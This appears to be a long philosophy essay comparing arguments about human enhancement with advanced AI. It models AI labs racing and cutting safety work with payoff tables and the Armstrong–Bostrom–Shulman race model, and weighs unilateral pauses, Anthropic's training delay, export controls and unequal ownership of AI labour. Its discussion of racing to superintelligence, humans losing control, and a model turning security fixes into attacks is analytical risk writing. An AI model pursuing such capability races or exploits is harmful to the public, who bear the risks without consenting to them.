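The defenders' reply does not help here, since no person found the proof. But the critics' objection doesn't obviously apply either. An athlete's record is hollow if he did not earn it, because records are supposed to measure what athletes can do, whereas a theorem about Hilbert spaces is equally true whoever proved it. A follower of Sandel can't complain that the proof came too easily, since Sandel admired DiMaggio's effortlessness and denied that striving was the point. He could say, correctly, that Claude's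 talents are not natural gifts, and argue that our admiration belongs to the engineers who built Claude and the mathematicians whose work it learned from. Their credit would be like the pharmacist's for an enhanced player's performance, except that there would be no player to claim the rest. Claude might deserve some credit if it were a subject, but the proof is not evidence of whether it is.

Credit would be a problem if a mathematician had put her own name on the paper, but the signature avoids this. Honest labelling is probably all that the objection about hollowness requires of AI-authored work. The objection gives no reason to keep AI away from problems whose solutions people need, such as curing blindness, because someone whose sight returns will not mind that no human discovered the cure.

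Mathematicians may still lose something, because many of them value the search as well as the answer. Kass thinks the best human activities have no goal beyond themselves, and that happiness lies in exercising one's powers well. Mathematicians can still exercise theirs on a five-page proof. They can read it, understand why the counterexample works and look for a simpler one, and that understanding will be their own. A million-line proof that only a computer could check would give them little beyond the answer.

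A mathematician who spends ten years on an open problem hopes to discover something no one knows. Chess players, who kept playing after computers overtook them, never had that aim in a game. If a rival solves the mathematician's problem first, she can try to be first on another. If AI systems come to solve nearly every such problem first, she can still enjoy working things out, but she will hardly ever be the first to know. This would be a real loss from advancing AI capabilities, and enhancing human mathematicians would not impose it in the same way, because the first to know would still be one of them.

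## Positional goods and races

Being the first to prove a theorem is valuable partly because only one person can be first. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value to one person depends on how much of them others have. He compared competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which helps one person see better but helps nobody if everyone does it. Some critics think that enhancing everyone's intelligence would be just as futile, and the race to build more capable AI may have a similar problem.

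The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift made the idea more precise in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). A degree helps someone get a job by putting her ahead of other applicants, so it becomes worth less when they get degrees too, even though she still knows as much. But many goods are only partly positional. Her education may also help her enjoy poetry, no matter how many other people have degrees.

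### If everyone is enhanced

Bostrom and Ord quote two critics who treat intelligence as mainly positional. Søren Holm argued that extra height, strength or intelligence improves a person's social status only until most other people have it as well, and asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everybody could go there. Kean Birch argued that if all parents select intelligent children, "any beneficial effect is nullified". Their objection needs four premises:

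1. Greater intelligence benefits a person mainly by putting her ahead of others.
2. If some parents enhance their children, other parents will do the same so that theirs do not fall behind.
3. When everyone gains equally, nobody gets ahead.
4. Enhancement costs money and carries some medical risk.
5. Therefore enhancing everyone leaves everyone worse off.

This could happen even if every parent chooses sensibly. For example, suppose two families, A and B, have children who will compete for the same job. The family whose child is ahead gains 10, and the other loses 10. Enhancing a child subtracts 4 from that family's result. Each cell in the table gives A's result first and B's second.

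| | B does not enhance | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not enhance** | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| **A enhances** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

A does better by enhancing whatever B does, since 6 is better than 0 and −4 is better than −10. The same is true for B. So both families enhance and end up at −4, and neither child gets ahead, although both families would have preferred that neither enhanced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A family that holds back alone makes its position worse, so avoiding this outcome takes an agreement or a law that binds both.

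Now suppose that enhancement also has an absolute benefit, one that does not depend on being ahead. It is worth *b* to the enhanced child's own family and *g* to the other family, perhaps because the child grows up to discover a useful drug. If both families enhance, each ends up with *b* + *g* − 4, so the conclusion flips once *b* + *g* is greater than 4. In general, if being ahead is worth *a* and enhancement costs *c*, the families are in a trap only when

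*b* + *g* < *c* < *a* + *b*

Families may also enhance too little. If *a* and *b* are both 1, *c* is 4 and *g* is 8, neither family will enhance, although each would gain 5 if both did. In that case, a government should subsidise enhancement rather than restrict it.

Defenders of enhancement think the absolute benefits of intelligence are large. In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), Bostrom contrasted traits such as height, which mostly help people compete, with traits such as health, which are good to have even if everyone has them. Buchanan adds that some abilities become more valuable as they spread. Literacy is an example, since being able to write is of little use if nobody else can read. Birch was right that if all children gain equally, none gains an advantage over the others, but they can all still be better off.

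Holm considered whether cleverer people would make more prudent decisions and useful inventions, but he thought there was little evidence that they would. That seems too sceptical, given how much of modern medicine depends on difficult research. Premise 1 is therefore probably false for intelligence in general. It is more plausible for extra height, or for a stimulant that everyone takes before the same entrance exam, and the objection works well against enhancements like these.

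### Yesterday's child

Competition may also continue from one generation to the next. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) warns of an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced people loses out to the next. In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) applies this to edited embryos. If editing improves quickly, children conceived in 2035 will have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Someone with an outdated device can replace it, but Sparrow thinks large genetic enhancements have to be made in the embryo, so a person gets only one set.

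Treatment does not have this problem, because it aims at health, and a cured patient stays cured when doctors find a better cure, whereas enhancement has no such end point. Sparrow also distinguishes obsolescence from ageing, which happens to everyone in the same way, and from having outdated skills, which a person can update by retraining. Obsolete genes would be ones that parents had once paid for and no longer wanted. This gives new support to Habermas's worry about designing children, because obsolescence normally happens to products. People might get used to being obsolete, and each could feel superior to somebody older. But Sparrow cites evidence that feeling inferior upsets people more than feeling superior pleases them.

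In the table's terms, however, obsolescence removes only *a*. A woman with an excellent memory can still learn languages easily after younger people with better memories enter the job market. She has lost her lead there but keeps the absolute benefit, which may be enough to make the enhancement worthwhile.

Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that Sparrow relies on speculation about rapid progress in gene editing. He reasonably answers that genetic enhancement is worth debating now only if progress will be rapid. He doubts that it will be, and one reason for doubt is that nobody can tell whether an edit has raised adult intelligence until the child grows up.

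AI models already become outdated within months, but this harms nobody in the way Sparrow fears, unless the models are themselves subjects of experience. Users can switch to a newer model. The pressure to keep up does carry over to laboratories, because a new model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better one, and the laboratory has to spend again to keep its place. AI could also make enhanced people obsolete before better gene editing does. A child conceived in 2030 would look for a first job in about 2050, when AI might do the work better than any gene-edited human.

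### Laboratories in the same table

Suppose A and B are now AI laboratories. Each can proceed carefully or race, which means training its next model as fast as possible and skipping some safety work. The absolute benefits of AI are large, so let *b* be 6, which would have been enough to get the two families out of the trap. Racing still subtracts 4 from a laboratory's payoff, and being ahead still adds 10. But skipping safety work also endangers everyone, so suppose each laboratory that races does expected damage of 5 to itself and 5 to its rival.

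| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −15, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −15 | −8, −8 |

Each laboratory again does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with −8. If each racing laboratory does damage *r* to itself and to the other, a race between the two is worthwhile only when *b* + *g* is greater than *c* + 2*r*. The table also leaves out the public, who face the same danger but cannot win. Careful development would eventually deliver most of the benefits of AI, so *b* is only the value of having them sooner, which may be much less than the value of having them at all.

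So the objection to universal enhancement carries over to AI for a different reason. Premise 1 is false, because a better medical model helps patients even if every company has one, but Premise 4 is much stronger, because the race also endangers people who never chose to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks. The problem may be more severe between states, since a government that expects a rival to use AI militarily will put a very high value on being ahead.

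### How rivalry affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

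Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

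*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. It falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a larger *μ*), and rises with enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*).

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to teams with the maximum enmity, *e* = 1, and a *μ* of 2. At that *μ*, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as gaining half the full range of skill.

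| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak will cut corners to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. With maximum enmity, a team that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. But when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, a race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. More teams can also make a race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If *μ* is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak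 teams cut corners and the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

The model is crude, with a single race, a single winner and equal enmity between all teams. Still, it suggests that enmity is worth reducing. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. The model also suggests a drawback to publishing capability measurements, as Anthropic did with its loss curve, since rivals learn how close they are. But secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement requires, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

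### Short generations and few players

A race between parents to enhance their children would be slow, and an enhanced child's advantage would not help her parents enhance their next child. An AI laboratory trains new models within months and can use each one to help build the next. If METR is right about how much AI already speeds up this work, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would make being ahead more valuable and falling behind more dangerous.

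On the other hand, a few AI companies can negotiate with each other, which millions of parents cannot do. An agreement on gene editing would have to cover every fertility clinic in the world. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) recounts how the first babies with edited DNA were born in China in 2018 after a single scientist, He Jiankui, went ahead with an experiment that others condemned. Frontier training requires enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than an experiment like his. But each violation would also matter more, because one laboratory that broke a pause might pressure all the others to resume, whereas the two edited babies did not force other parents to edit theirs.

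Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one laboratory stop capability research unilaterally, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals do not pause too. In the table for laboratories, pausing while the other races lowers a laboratory's payoff in each round by 7, from −8 to −15, while a mutual pause raises it by 8. With ten more rounds remaining, a one-round trial pause is worthwhile if the rival's chance of joining is above about 9%. This assumes that a lost round does no lasting damage, which is doubtful if leads compound. Irving also admits that evidence of whether a rival has really paused would be ambiguous, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence.

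Another plan, which resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is for the more responsible companies to build powerful AI first, then use their lead to make it safe. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) attributes this plan to the essayist Scott Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA*. According to a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander would prefer a pause that includes everyone or, failing that, one among the companies most concerned about alignment.

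In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a longer lead takes fewer risks, which gives some support to the plan of accelerating to gain a lead and then using it to work on safety. But Buterin objects that in practice this plan amounts to racing because "we are the good guys". This is a serious problem, since every laboratory can believe that about itself. If two laboratories both accelerate for this reason, neither may gain a lead.

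### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. In effect, this makes a reputation for safety a positional good. Companies that compete for it may not gain on one another, but the public benefits from the safety work, much as *g* benefited the other family. The weakness is that the companies are competing to *look* safe to recruits, who cannot see everything that matters for safety.

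Amodei admits that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) concludes that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

Anthropic's training delay is a chance to see how much a company will slow down on its own. According to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI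 model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, and he hopes to nudge other companies towards a wider slowdown (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

Anthropic's delay, which gives up six weeks of pretraining, probably has a tiny effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. The postponement is only about a twentieth of the six weeks because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

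Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic keeps doing this, it will delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

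These estimates measure only lost time, and the delay has other purposes. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the model and catch up, and six weeks of work on alignment might prevent a serious fault. But the delay is useful as a signal only if other companies believe it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Outsiders cannot check this, but CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. Evaluators like these could tell one laboratory whether another was holding back. Without such checks, even a few companies would find it hard to keep an agreement.

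In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days. Even if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, and nothing that advances the race happens during each wait, the total delay would be only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. The payoff table predicts Amodei's reluctance to go much further alone, but that reluctance is not obviously wrong. Another reader of the post, RogerDearnaley, defends it with an example. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% when somebody else does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

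The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens when one laboratory drops out. If each racing laboratory adds its own danger, as in the table, dropping out makes everyone safer even if the rest continue. But dropping out may only let a less careful company win if the danger comes mainly from whoever finishes first. The second view is more plausible for a race to superintelligence, but a laboratory that relies on it needs a good reason to think that it is the more careful one, because its rivals may be making the same assumption about themselves.

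Both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have called for limits that would also apply to their competitors, as players in a prisoner's dilemma should if they understand their situation. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports a letter by laboratory employees on the need to be able to slow development, and argues that companies and governments must prepare to cooperate before they need to. An agreement among American companies alone would not be enough. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to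 build AI first. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development too, but as slowly as he could without losing to China.

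## Unequal access and ownership

The two families who competed for one job could both afford to enhance their children, but many real families could not, at least in the early years. One of the oldest objections to human enhancement is that the rich would get it first and pass on their advantages, becoming a hereditary class. More capable AI raises a similar worry about who can use it, and another about who owns the work it does.

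### A genetic aristocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned of such a class in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), as did the law professor Maxwell Mehlman in *Wondergenes* (2003). Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler had already examined unequal access to genetic technology in *From Chance to Choice* (2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the feared outcome as a split between an elite "genobility" and an underprivileged "genpoor". The argument runs:

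1. Enhancements will be expensive at first, so rich families will get them before anyone else.
2. Enhanced people will use their abilities to become richer and more influential, which will help them get the next enhancements first too.
3. Parents will pass genetic enhancements on to their children.
4. The enhanced will exclude or dominate everyone else.
5. Therefore a society that cannot make access fair should restrict enhancement.

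Not every inequality is unjust, so Premise 4 must claim more than that some people would be better off than others. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) describes what else might make an inequality unjust. Suppose most people gained abilities that let them work together in new, more complex and very productive ways. Anyone without these abilities could hardly take part, and would in effect be newly disabled. A woman in a wheelchair who cannot get into a courthouse can complain of injustice even if she is well off, and unenhanced people could make the same complaint. Domination is a separate wrong. For example, denying American women the vote until 1920 was unjust even to those who lived comfortably.

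### Why access might spread

Defenders of enhancement reply that useful technologies seldom remain limited to the rich. Calculators and mobile phones became cheap, and drugs do too once their patents expire. Buchanan and colleagues add that some cognitive drugs work best for people who start with less ability, so wide access to them would narrow the gap in ability. Where prices stay high, somebody else can pay, as governments already do for vaccines and for teaching children to read, and as the International Olympic Committee did when it gave every team at the Sydney Games the new "FastSkin" swimming suits.

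Another reply is that a ban would only level down, taking something from the rich and giving nothing to the poor. This is convincing as long as unenhanced people keep what they had. It is much less convincing if they would become newly disabled, because a ban would then protect them from a real loss. Buchanan and colleagues also doubt that bans would work. Nobody can reliably predict which inventions will make injustice worse, and research that one country prohibits tends to move to another.

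They would rather speed up diffusion. They propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which states would create by treaty. It would award prizes for inventions that reduce injustice and keep a watchlist of inventions that spread too slowly. The institute would notify the producer privately and later issue a public warning. If nothing improved, it could authorise countries to license the invention to other manufacturers without the owner's permission, for perhaps one to ten years and only where the problem existed. The owner would receive a fair price, lower than a monopolist could charge but high enough to keep invention worthwhile. An assembly of 32 would decide, with eight members each from industrialised countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and innovating firms. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four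 groups, so the industrialised countries and the firms could delay it together. They hope producers would usually lower their prices to avoid a licence.

This is a sensible remedy for a single expensive invention. But a lead can persist even if every invention eventually reaches everyone. Suppose the rich get each new enhancement ten years before the poor. If enhancements add 5 points of ability every decade, the poor will always be 5 points behind, and if the gain doubles every decade, so does the gap. Enhanced people might also use their influence to block the licences. And a cheaper embryo treatment comes too late for anyone already born, whereas an adult can start taking a drug on the day its price falls.

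### What a fixed level of capability costs

The reply about falling prices is stronger for people who use AI as a tool than it is for enhancement. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on offer.

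Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same range. In April 2025 an OpenAI model used about 43 million tokens to get 27% on a hard mathematics test. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

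Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token and ignored how many more tokens newer models write. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years, a fall of only 1.9-fold a year. But models in this class also keep improving, so buyers gain more than the fall in price.

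Gundlach and colleagues find that frontier models, by contrast, became three to eighteen times more expensive to run each year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on one reasoning test. So a student with a small budget can have something like last year's best model while a bank has this year's, which is the same moving gap as in the example of the ten-year delay. Epoch AI also cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

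### Who uses AI

Use of generative AI is unequal despite low prices. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people who have used a generative AI product, based on its own usage data and adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The table combines its 2025 figures with the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The Global North and South are roughly the world's richer and poorer countries.

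| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

The gap is growing, but it is too early to call it permanent. The ratio between the two shares has risen only from 1.75 to 1.79. The gap would widen at first even if poorer countries were following the same path a year or two later, and it would close only once adoption in richer countries levelled off. The estimates are also rough, with limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

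*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. But the United States, which has most of the leading AI laboratories, had a usage rate of only 31.3% in early 2026, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates. AI use also varies widely within rich countries. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports an OECD finding that large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm.

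In the poorest places, the price of a chatbot is probably not the main obstacle. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. A chatbot subsidy would do little for someone without electricity. Language also matters. Countries where most people speak a language with little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages or voice calls on basic phones. Each country would adapt these tools to its own languages and needs.

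### How long a lead lasts

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones. The average lag was about three months in October 2025, and by May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months. In computer security, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

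These may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

Even ten months is short compared with the twenty years a patent normally lasts or the two decades an enhanced child takes to grow up. Several companies choose to publish their weights, so no treaty organisation has had to force these releases. But the length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it matters. Epoch AI found that a four-month delay corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would produce a 16-point gap.

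### When the owner will not sell

Cheaper models and subsidies help only if the owner is willing to supply the capability. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking skill. A small hospital could not have bought access at any price.

The case for restricting access to a model is that every additional user might be an attacker or have their access stolen by one. But the people left out may need the model most, since large organisations already have security teams and small ones often don't. Both arguments get stronger as the model becomes more capable, because being without it is worse and sharing it is more dangerous. Most human enhancements create less of a conflict, because giving one more person a good memory, for example, seldom endangers anyone else.

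One way to reduce the conflict is to share what the capability produces instead of the capability itself. When a Glasswing participant repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. The hospital benefits too, except where it relies on unusual software that no participant has checked. Another way is to release the model but block its dangerous uses. In June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

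Governments can also withhold a capability. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. A government has a better claim than a company to decide what is too dangerous to release. But it answers only to its own citizens, and a restriction that protects them may leave people elsewhere without a tool they rely on. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were withholding details of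 the new arrangements. Without those details, people whom a restriction disadvantages cannot judge whether the danger justifies it.

The institute that Buchanan and his co-authors propose would not solve this problem. It is designed for owners who charge too much. A licence to make a drug can expire after five years, but a licence to copy a dangerous model's weights would be permanent in practice, because nobody can recall the copies. The institute's procedure is more useful here than its remedy of licensing. A restriction on a model could have an expiry date, published reasons and some compensation for those it excludes, such as free help with security.

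An expiry date would also reflect how little time a restriction gains. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. If open models reach the same level of hacking ability as closed ones six or seven months later, a company that withholds a model gives defenders about half a year, which is worth having if they use it. After that, attackers have a comparable tool, so it is much harder to justify keeping small organisations from using the original model to defend themselves.

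### Who owns the labour

So far AI has been a tool. When it augments its user, in Erler and Müller's sense, equal access does much to equalize the benefits, but this changes when AI does the whole job.

An enhanced worker owns her improved labour. If a drug let a designer work twice as fast, she could sell twice as many designs, and if her employer refused to pay her more, she could leave. Allhoff, Lin and colleagues (2009) ask in *Ethics of Human Enhancement* whether enhanced people might count as someone's intellectual property. A company could own the patent on a drug or a gene edit and charge a great deal for it, but it could not own the designer. By contrast, an AI agent's labour belongs to whoever runs the agent, which earns no wage and cannot take its skills to a competitor.

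The best measure of how much paid work AI agents can do is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They give agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, met it on about 21%. The index covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished product, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and most of what a manager does, so Fable 5.2's score doesn't mean that AI could replace 41% of workers.

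A simple calculation shows what the change means to a client. Suppose a freelancer charges *w* for a project. The client can let an agent try first, at a total cost of *c* for running it and checking the result. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the client hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Trying the agent first saves money when

*c* < *p* · *w*

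For a $1,000 project, the agent of October 2025 was worth trying only if running it and checking its work cost less than $25. For Fable 5.2 the limit is $413. If the actual cost is $100, the client expects to pay $687 altogether and saves $313. The freelancer's expected income from the project drops from $1,000 to $587. (The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work, and that the index is a fair guide to this kind of project.)

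The freelancer may have the same chatbot as her client, on the same terms, and still lose out because he can now get what she used to sell without her. Falling prices help her as a user but make this problem worse, because they give more clients a reason to try the agent first. She can use agents herself to take on more projects, but so can every other freelancer, and competition will push her fee down towards what it costs to run an agent and check its work. She keeps an advantage only in what agents still do badly, such as understanding what a vague client really wants.

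She could still come out ahead, because cheaper design might create enough extra demand that freelancers earn more in total, and as a consumer she would benefit from everything else that AI made cheaper. Competition determines who gets the rest of the gain. If many companies offer similar models, the savings go mostly to clients and their customers. Gundlach and colleagues find some evidence of this, since prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, which suggests shrinking profit margins. If only one or two companies can do a valuable kind of work, they can keep much of the gain.

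Making model weights free doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to own the chips that run the models. A freelancer who downloads an excellent model can run a few copies at most, while a company with a data centre can run thousands. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

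The losses may fall first on workers in rich countries. *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) reports a World Bank finding that jobs in rich countries are over three times as likely as jobs in poorer countries to involve work that generative AI could automate. But rich countries also have most of the companies that will earn the profits, and their governments can tax those profits to support people who lose work. If Malawi's government gave every citizen a chatbot, it would still have no claim on profits made in California. So the division between owners and workers may also become a division between countries.

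### Genes, shares and copies

Only human enhancement could create a hereditary biological class. If rich parents edited their embryos, their descendants might inherit the advantage without paying again, and no government could decently take it away. With AI, people would inherit shares in companies rather than biological abilities, and a family that owned enough shares could stay rich for generations without being any more intelligent than other families. Governments could undo this kind of class more easily, by taxing inheritances or buying shares on behalf of all citizens, unless the owners had become powerful enough to prevent it.

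AI models are easy to copy, which can either spread the benefits of AI or concentrate them. Once a model exists, running another copy takes only computing power, whereas enhancing another person takes another dose or operation, so AI tools can spread much faster than enhancements. However, a rich family can enhance only the children it has, while a company can run as many agents as its chips allow. The inequality between those who own AI labour and those who don't could therefore grow much larger than any inequality between enhanced and unenhanced workers.

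For AI as a tool, Premise 1 is true only for a while, so policies that speed diffusion are a better response than a ban. For AI as labour, Premise 3 is false as a claim about biology, but the argument still holds because owners can reinvest their profits in more chips and pass their shares on to their children. Wider access to chatbots does not answer this version of the objection, because the people it concerns may already have them. A better response is to tax the profits or widen ownership of the companies and their chips.

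## Enhanced humans and AI systems: shared values, status and power

An owner of AI labour can get rich at other people's expense without wishing them harm. Some opponents of enhancement fear that much more capable people would do something worse than increase inequality, and would enslave or kill everyone else. Others have asked whether such people would be entitled to rule, or whether their interests would count for more than ours. These fears and questions are about beings smarter than we are, so they might apply at least as well to AI. Yet some of the people who worry most about AI also want to make humans much smarter.

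### Would the enhanced dominate everyone else?

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) expect cloning to lead to attempts to make "better" children, which, if successful, would create a new species or subspecies. They think its members would probably regard ordinary people as inferior, even as savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might foresee this and kill them first. Because of this potential for genocide, they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They propose a treaty that would require states to ban starting a pregnancy with an embryo that is cloned or carries intentional heritable changes. They argue that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could decide to do it.

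Their argument requires a sharp division between two groups as well as a gap in power, and genetic differences alone might not create that division. Suppose enhancement raised average IQ by 30 points and left the standard deviation at 15. In a country with ten million unenhanced people, about 230,000 would still score above the average enhanced person. With a 50-point gain, only about 4,000 would.

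But people have often persecuted neighbours who hardly differed from them. One reader of *New cause area*, an essay that argues for increasing human intelligence, imagines that Bulgarians adopt genetic enhancement while Romanians ban it, and expects the Bulgarians to treat the Romanians as inferiors. The author replies that enhanced children would vary too much, and grow up in too many places, to form a distinct class, as long as the technology is cheap and legal everywhere. That condition is important because a national ban would divide enhanced from unenhanced people by nationality.

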